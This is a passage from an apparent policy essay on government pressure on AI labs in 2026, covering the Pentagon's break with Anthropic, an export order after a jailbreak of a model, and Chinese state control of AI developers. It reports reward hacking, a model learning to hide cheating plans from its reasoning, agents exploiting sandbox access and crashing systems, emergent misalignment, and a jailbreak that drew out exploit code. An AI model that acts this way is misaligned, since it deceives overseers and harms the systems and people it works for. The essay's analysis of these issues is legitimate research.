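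The government never tried to compel retraining. It had an easier option, since Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks and was already deploying frontier models tuned for military use. Hallard's scenario depends on the government wanting one lab's model badly enough to fight for it. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, a government can punish a lab that refuses and buy from another.

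Competition between labs protected Anthropic's researchers from an order to retrain Claude, since the Pentagon could use another supplier, but it also made their objection easy to ignore. *We Will Not Be Divided* called on every lab to refuse together. If they had, their refusal would have carried more weight, because the Pentagon would have had no comparable American supplier. But the Pentagon would also have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act against them.

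The predicted financial collapse did not happen either. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Yet on 19 November, eight weeks after the appeals court upheld the designation, the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. The next morning Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The price slid back towards $83, although it had started falling before he spoke. Reports of the company's total value conflict, but all put it above a trillion dollars.

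That is good evidence against the idea that a public fight with the White House is enough to cut off a lab's funding. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the spiral, because Hallard's investors panic after well-known researchers resign and it becomes plausible that the state will take the lab's technology, and Anthropic's investors saw neither. The government had also retreated from the most damaging part of Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. Without that concession, every large company with a defence contract might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude.

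Outsiders would find Hallard's slowdown hard to detect even if it had begun. Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks after the break, but it must have trained the model well before then. Nothing in the public record suggests that its researchers worked less hard, and they had no particular reason to slow down, since nobody had ordered them to do anything they objected to.

### What compelled retraining would involve

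An engineer can turn off a separate filter, but to remove refusals that come from training, the lab has to train the model further, for example on thousands of requests it used to refuse, paired with answers that comply.

Making a model comply is fairly easy. Researchers outside the labs have repeatedly removed the refusals from published models with a modest amount of extra training. The danger is that this training may also change other behaviour. In 2025 a group led by Jan Betley trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans. The experiment does not prove that an order like the Pentagon's would have such effects. Its training data taught the model to deceive users, whereas a soldier who asks for help with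 targeting wants an honest answer. But it supports Hallard's point that officials who order one change can't be sure of getting only that change.

Labs already make versions of their models with fewer refusals for government customers. Anthropic did so with Claude Gov, apparently without harm, and its customers reported only good performance. Relaxing a refusal is an ordinary product decision when the lab agrees to it, has time to test the result and can stop if the tests go badly. Compulsion would remove the lab's right to stop, and perhaps also its time to test. An alignment team that found the retrained model behaving strangely in other areas would have to report this to an agency that had already decided it wanted the model.

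It is unsettled whether the government can order a company to change a model's behaviour. The Defense Production Act has mostly been used to put government orders ahead of others and to expand the supply of things that factories already know how to make. Hallard notes that it is unclear whether the act can compel a company to create a new product, even one as simple as a ventilator, and that some commentators think an order to change a model's behaviour could raise new constitutional questions. Lin's ruling would not settle those questions, because she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and did not have to decide whether the state may dictate a model's behaviour. A court like the one in Washington, which gave the Pentagon's security judgments considerable weight, might well defer to the Pentagon in an emergency.

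### Who would leave first, and who might stay

Hallard gives three reasons why senior alignment researchers would be the first to leave. They tend to have strong convictions, they have earned enough to give up unvested shares, and compelled retraining would undo their own work. The last reason probably matters most. A chip engineer or product manager could keep doing much the same work under a retraining order, but an alignment researcher might have to design the training that removed a safeguard and then approve the result. The researchers who best understand how the model was trained to refuse would also be the most useful for removing its refusals, so managers would find it hard to leave them off the project.

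Wealth would make it easier for researchers to leave. Hallard thought that a surprising proportion of core researchers already had tens of millions of dollars, and Anthropic's share sale should let more of its staff turn their holdings into cash. Other labs would also want to hire them. OpenAI's history shows how quickly others can follow once a few respected people have left.

But the 2024 departures from OpenAI reflected disapproval of its managers, whereas a government order would come from outside the company. If Anthropic fought the order and lost, its researchers might blame the Pentagon and stay loyal to the company. Moving to a rival might not help them either, since the Pentagon wanted the same clause in every AI contract.

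Some would stay because, if the careful people left, the lab would retrain the model anyway and nobody on the project would know which side effects to look for. Resigning from Los Alamos in 1944 cleared Joseph Rotblat's conscience but did not slow the bomb's development. A researcher who remained could at least test the altered model and warn its users about what else had changed. But this argument can also keep people in place long after their warnings have stopped having any effect, as it did with the reactor engineers of the early 1970s.

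A lab could make it easier for researchers to stay. It could confine the change to a separate government model, as Anthropic already does with Claude Gov, and leave the version everyone else uses unchanged. It could also excuse researchers who objected from the retraining but let them test the results. Neither measure would help unless the government accepted it, and Hegseth's remarks about vendors and vetoes suggest that this Pentagon would be suspicious of both.

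The threat of resignation may also lose force over time. Hallard concedes that his whole scenario depends on labs needing a few hundred irreplaceable people, and that every lab is trying to automate their work. He argues that a lab that depends on 200 such researchers breaks under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have decades of practice at managing. He thinks the government might wait until research is largely automated, and that over a long enough period this may be the most likely outcome.

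If AI systems did most of a lab's research, people would have more reason to check what those systems were doing, but the remaining alignment researchers would have less power to insist on it. Hallard calls it an open question whether alignment research can be automated to that degree. He accepts that the last 50 people at a lab might keep great influence indefinitely because nobody can replace their judgment. An official who wanted to order a lab to retrain its model could not know which would happen, and would have a reason to wait and see how many of those people the lab still needed.

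## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic's owners, managers and research plan stayed the same, but an unknown number of its staff lost the legal right to work with models they may have helped to build.

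### The letter and the reasons for it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests, especially for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

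Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to press accounts collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, Amazon's chief executive told officials about the finding and the National Security Agency confirmed it. The Treasury secretary and the White House cyber director then told Amodei that the public should lose access to the model.

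*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. An unnamed official gave Axios the same account (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) and added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor reported a further motive, the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

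None of these reasons appeared in the letter. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it, though some newspapers described it as Trump's order. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to send either model to any country or give access to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story).

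### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reported that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and Anthropic had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier lab could release new models.

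The company also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested its claim more thoroughly. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The centre could no longer publish its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of this.

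### The shutdown and the return of access

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff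 could therefore legally use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version built for the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Some accounts, including *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), instead date the return of public access to 30 June.

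In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

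### Whom the deemed-export rule covers

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing technology or source code with a foreign person can count as an export even if nothing is sent abroad. The rule treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so whether an employer needs a licence normally depends on both the technology and that country. For example, a company might need a licence to show a design to an engineer from China but not to one from Canada.

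The regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people granted asylum. Lutnick's letter used this definition, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the order did not bar permanent residents. Anthropic's announcement said "foreign nationals", a term that could easily be read to include them. A rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, could not use its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrects this, since Karpathy has a green card. The employees at risk were those on temporary visas and those working at Anthropic's offices abroad.

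In other respects the order went well beyond normal practice. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and has often done so to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns technology that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. He applied it to people of every foreign nationality, so a British or Canadian researcher on a work visa needed a licence just as a Russian one did.

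The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the opposite view, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, because a customer who uses cloud software receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government will probably argue that a rival can train its own model on many of another model's answers (distillation), so access transfers part of the technology. But the essay questions whether the mere possibility of copying is enough, since the regulations already exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct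 the source code from it.

These doubts help customers more than they help researchers. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving an employee access to them is probably a release of technology. Interpretability researchers work directly with the weights. A court could therefore strike down the ban on customers but leave the ban on foreign researchers in place.

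Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, before any court had to rule on it.

### What happened inside Anthropic

Officials gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to disable the models, according to a New York Times report summarized in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Employees' private group chats quickly filled with messages, and managers had to prepare customers for the disruption. Many staff came to believe the administration was singling out their company.

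Nobody outside Anthropic appears to know how many employees lost access, which research stopped, or whether the order affected alignment or interpretability work. The company's two public statements cover customers and safeguards but not its research. They also do not make clear whether its American employees could keep using the models internally after the public shutdown.

The damage was probably limited, because researchers could still use the older models and a two-week pause does not ruin a project that takes months. Foreign researchers whose studies needed the newest model would have had to wait or hand the study to an American colleague. Rozenshtein worried that a ban on access to the weights would shut out some of the people needed to fix the weakness that had alarmed the government. Anthropic finished its new classifier within 18 days, so the ban did not prevent the repair, though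 it may have slowed it.

The agreement that ended the ban could affect alignment research for longer than the ban did. Anthropic promised to set up dedicated teams for priorities it shares with the government, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and lend its expertise in safety and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It has not said where the people and chips will come from. Before the launch, it had moved staff from various teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyber misuse. The new work may produce better tests of AI systems generally, but it began as a response to officials' worries about hacking, and alignment teams compete for the same researchers and chips.

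### For and against the order

The best argument for the order is that some mistakes with dangerous software are irreversible. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak had given a hostile state those abilities, fixing it later would not have undone any attacks. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that stopping access first and debating the technical merits afterwards was the conservative choice, and finds the government's case persuasive. The department can also point out that it settled the matter in under three weeks and that Fable 5 returned with a stronger safeguard against the jailbreak technique.

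Amodei had made part of this case himself in an essay published earlier that month. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control of AI systems. He wanted the decision to rest on a third party's assessment, and Amazon's researchers were arguably a third party. He also asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, which the unexplained letter did not provide.

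Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested in Fortune (2026) that some of the people most worried about AI, perhaps including safety-minded employees at Anthropic, might have welcomed the order because it could slow AI development. This is speculation, and the staff reaction that the New York Times described was mostly resentment. Still, a researcher who wants labs to release models more slowly may object more to how this decision was made than to the decision itself.

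The first argument against the order is that the evidence for it seems to have been weak. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The government had no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous. Ten days before the letter, Trump had given several departments 60 days to write one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

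Officials could also ask a company to restrict a model voluntarily. They asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so under protest (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request, so the government may have thought it had no gentler options left. But requiring a licence for foreigners was an odd way to stop a jailbreak that Americans could use just as well.

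The ban on Anthropic's own foreign staff has the weakest justification. A researcher who works on the underlying model does not need a jailbreak. A ban could make sense as protection against spies, but officials gave no public reason to suspect these employees. Lutnick also exempted them from the Mythos 5 controls in his first revision, when most of the public still had no access. The ban on staff looks more like a consequence of the legal tool Lutnick chose than a considered judgment about them.

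The order could still do lasting harm. The critic Gary Marcus predicted in Fortune that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. There is no evidence yet that it did. The order lasted only eighteen days, and few people would move to another continent over a rule no longer in force. But researchers on visas now know that a single letter can cut them off from their work the same day, and labs abroad can mention this when recruiting them.

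### How many researchers a longer ban would affect

The labs do not publish the nationalities of their research staff, so any estimate of a longer ban's effect has to use indirect evidence. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the rest in other countries. These figures overstate the share whom an order like Lutnick's would affect, because they record where people studied rather than their citizenship, many of the researchers have since become permanent residents or citizens, and the sample includes university researchers. They still suggest that a rule based on citizenship would affect a large part of the field.

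*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. The foreign share of lab staff may therefore shrink, but a lab that lost its foreign researchers to a new rule would also find them harder to replace.

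A state project that did classified work would probably rely on security clearances instead of export licences, and clearances exclude more people. Generally only American citizens can hold a clearance, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners whose skills the government badly needs. Permanent residents, whom the June order did not bar, would lose access too. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or three if married to a citizen, and a researcher on a temporary visa has to get a green card first.

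Citizens would also have to wait for clearances. Government figures from early 2025 put the average time for a new top-secret clearance at roughly eight months, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Investigators were working through a large backlog then, so the wait in 2026 may be shorter. They look closely at relatives and contacts abroad, which can lengthen the process for citizens born in other countries. Agencies sometimes grant interim access while an investigation continues. Organizations also need approval, which took Anthropic 18 months.

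### An illustration with a team of 20

This example uses invented numbers, since no lab has published real ones. An alignment team has 20 members. Ten are American citizens and ten are foreign nationals, of whom four are permanent residents and six have temporary visas. Two of the citizens already have a top-secret clearance. The other eight apply on the first day and wait eight months, and the government turns one of them down. Nobody resigns and the team hires nobody.

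| Rule | Members with access on the first day | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order like that of June, with staff exempted after two weeks | 14 (30% lost) | 20 (none lost) | 20 (none lost) |
| The same order, kept in force with no licences granted | 14 (30% lost) | 14 (30% lost) | 14 (30% lost) |
| Clearance required before any access | 2 (90% lost) | 2 (90% lost) | 9 (55% lost) |
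| Clearance required, but citizens keep access while they wait | 10 (50% lost) | 10 (50% lost) | 9 (55% lost) |

The strict clearance rule causes most of its damage in the first eight months, when it keeps out citizens who will eventually qualify. Letting them work while they wait for clearance preserves access for eight people during that period. It does not help the ten foreign members, who account for nearly all the loss after a year.

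Resignations would make the losses permanent. If the export order stayed in force for a year and three of the six researchers on visas left during that time, the team would have 17 members when the government lifted the order. The three who left might be working for a lab in another country.

Counting the people who still have access is a crude way to measure a team's capacity. It overstates the loss because researchers without access can still study older models, write software and develop theory. But it can also understate the loss because team members are not interchangeable. If the only person who understands the tools for reading a model's internal activity is on a visa, the team could lose 5 percent of its members and most of its interpretability work. The remaining members would also have to spend time learning the experiments their colleagues left unfinished.

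New recruits would face the same delays. A manager could hire people who already have clearances, perhaps from defence contractors, but few of them would know how to study a frontier model. Anyone who did get access could lose it later if the agency withdrew their clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer's.

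## State direction of AI developers in China

The Chinese government has directed its AI companies for years through controls that it adjusts as the industry grows, whereas the American measures against Anthropic in 2026 were sudden and partly improvised. Most of China's leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are private companies that compete with one another. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize a lab when it can already influence the lab's data, chips, products and partners. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable.

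China's experience provides limited evidence of how state direction affects alignment teams. Chinese labs had few alignment researchers when the controls began, so the state had no established teams to keep or break up.

### Party organizations, shares and registration

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with at least three full party members, and China's company law, revised in 2023, requires firms to support the organization's activities. These organizations can pass the party's priorities on to managers. Their influence inside AI labs is unclear, and nobody appears to have documented one intervening in safety research.

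State shareholdings are small but can carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to choose one of its three directors. In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. The only exception was a national AI investment fund, which invested directly and can vote. TrendForce (2026) puts the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan, or about 0.3 percent of the company at the reported valuation.

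Liang still controls DeepSeek. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, attributes DeepSeek's valuation partly to an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. That expectation probably influences the company more than the fund's votes do.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess their services against the state's security rules and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Labs that want Chinese customers therefore have to train their models to meet those rules.

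### Guidance on chips

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market and to cancel their orders for it, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Inc. Russia. By November the government had barred foreign chips from new state-funded data centres. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*, citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators had stopped ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in any new data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

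Engineers who met Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and said that adapting models to them took a lot of engineering time. Several people at Chinese labs blamed American export controls for reducing safety testing, since a lab short of chips is more likely to test less thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to Beijing's guidance, which pushes labs towards weaker chips for the sake of self-reliance. Both policies leave alignment researchers competing for less computing power.

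### Limits on travel and exports

Early in 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, describes the warning as advice rather than a ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal how advanced Chinese AI was, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations.

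The limits had become stricter by 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the policy as an informal exit ban without judicial review. Published outbound investment regulations, in force since 1 July, also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

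The Chinese limits leave researchers with their models but make it harder for them to meet foreign colleagues or take a job overseas. The American order in June did nearly the reverse, as Lutnick's letter took away foreign researchers' access to two models but left them free to travel. Researchers in China can still move between Chinese labs, but those labs offer few alignment jobs. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* contrasts San Francisco and London, where worrying about AI can be a well-paid career, with China, where it is "more of a hobby". No public evidence shows that the limits were aimed at safety researchers or stopped a particular safety project. Foreign scientists still take part in Chinese events, as the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio did at a safety forum in Shanghai in July.

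Proposed export rules could affect a more important source of outside contact, the model weights that many Chinese developers publish and that researchers anywhere can examine without permission. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of models with at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), among other thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source releases would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences.

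ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register covered exports since the day the rules were announced. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week, according to a state media affiliate cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The rules have not so far cut off foreign access to Chinese models, but they give officials a way to do so.

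The draft could also create work for safety researchers. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI with powerful cyber abilities, including escaping sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test models) and copying itself. A company would have to test for those abilities to know whether the ban applied to its model.

### Content control and alignment

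The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have mostly used it for public order. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice it meant security and control of information. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* similarly reports that a substantial part of the CAC's testing checks whether a model's answers fit the party's definition of safety.

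Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers had to build one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, including questions on politics and history. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. Alignment teams elsewhere also collect prompts, train refusals and check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests. An engineer who has done this work for political content can also do it for questions about weapons.

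A content test compares a model's answers with a list of things the state already prohibits. An alignment researcher may want to know whether a model would sabotage a task if it believed nobody was watching, and a content test would not reveal this. The state can therefore get models that reliably say what it wants without learning how they would act as unsupervised agents.

Content control may interfere with alignment research. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested 15 models in 2025 and classed sensitive material in the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 as a "content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If a lab responded by training a model to keep such material out of its reasoning, that reasoning could become less useful for catching bad behaviour. OpenAI researchers found in 2025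 that when a model was penalized for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. There is no evidence that DeepSeek has responded to CAICT's tests with this kind of training.

Strict content rules have not made models hard to misuse. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers used a simple jailbreak to get accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from R1. The tests were informal, but they suggest regulators were checking for other things.

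### Alignment research outside the companies

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, has tracked Chinese research on the subject in the most detail. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that produced a substantial portion of them. Subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. The count is more than two years old and gives little indication of quality. Concordia's later newsletters describe papers on supervising systems smarter than people, and one, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, describes papers on interpretability and on agents that disguise misaligned actions. Alignment teams at American labs study the same subjects.

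State-backed institutions do much of China's AI safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory studies interpretability and the safety of agents. It trains its own large models, so its researchers can examine a model's internal activity and earlier versions. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies for that kind of access. But the Shanghai laboratory competes with the companies whose models it might test, and Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand to see those models before release. In Beijing, a group led by Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks and has built a safety benchmark.

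China has no single counterpart to the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the country's self-described equivalent, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but it is a network of existing organizations. Its main visible role has been to represent China abroad.

Official interest in loss of control has grown. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked it a medium-to-low priority in November 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a national framework published on 14 September 2026 warns that models might access resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. The committee behind the framework, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's supervision. The framework does not require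 developers to act when a model reaches a given level of ability.

### Safety work inside the companies

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, according to the state newspaper China Daily. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and support research on frontier risks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already signed international commitments at the Seoul AI summit that May.

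The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and only nine models had results at or before launch (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model. It counted different sizes and versions separately, so a company that published results only for its main model and also released ten smaller ones would score badly. The firm gave no comparable figure for American labs and warned that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

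There is even less evidence about safety staff. ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, led by a former TikTok executive. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality, little of which is alignment research. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models, but a company can do both without a dedicated alignment team.

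The companies do publish some relevant research. In June, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team on rewarding coding agents concluded that reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, was "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Qwen's engineers had a commercial reason to study this, because an agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that other technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems.

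Staff who find a serious problem may have no safe way to make it public. Colville notes that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy and that companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai removed from its website a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

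### Whether state control crowds out alignment research

The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from the labs. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that existing rules were already a burden, and the labs generally treated safety as compliance. A company with a small safety staff has to run the registration tests, but it can postpone work on deception for years without breaking a rule. Control of the agenda, the third condition for continuity, may therefore be weak even though no official has told anyone to stop studying alignment.

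But the labs probably would not have had large alignment teams even without these controls. Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones using fewer chips, and most earned little from text models in China. Anthropic, by contrast, had safety researchers among its founders. Concordia recorded a substantial increase in relevant research in the months after registration became compulsory, but that growth came largely from universities and state laboratories, so it does not show that the companies' teams were unaffected.

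The state may have done more to hold back alignment research through its control of charities. American and British safety research grew partly on private donations, which paid for people and organizations outside the labs. ChinaTalk reports that independent safety work in China has "basically no money", although the country has 539 billionaires. A 2016 law puts charitable work under the party's leadership, and officials want charities to provide approved services such as poverty relief rather than set their own agendas. ChinaTalk concludes that this leaves the state to lead on safety.

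No Chinese lab has published the size or budget of its safety staff before and after 2023, so outsiders cannot measure crowding out directly. Beijing could also use its controls to expand safety work. If the CAC added tests for deception or sabotage to registration, every lab that wanted Chinese customers would have to hire people who could run them, though some labs would probably do only enough to pass. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. That view would also affect how Beijing responded to an American national project. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she discusses how a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open weights. The government's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would restrict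 access rather than share what had happened, and foreign researchers would then lose the models they can now study freely.

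## Proposals for a single national project that buys time for safety

Chinese state control has left several labs competing with one another. Advocates of a single American project want to end such competition in the United States, and their best argument is that this would give safety researchers more time. Suppose one American lab leads the world, a second American lab is a month behind, and the best foreign lab is eight months behind. The leader can delay a model for about a month of extra safety work before its domestic rival overtakes it. If the government merged the two American labs, their nearest competitor would be eight months behind, and the merged project could spend much of that time on alignment.

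### Aschenbrenner's government project

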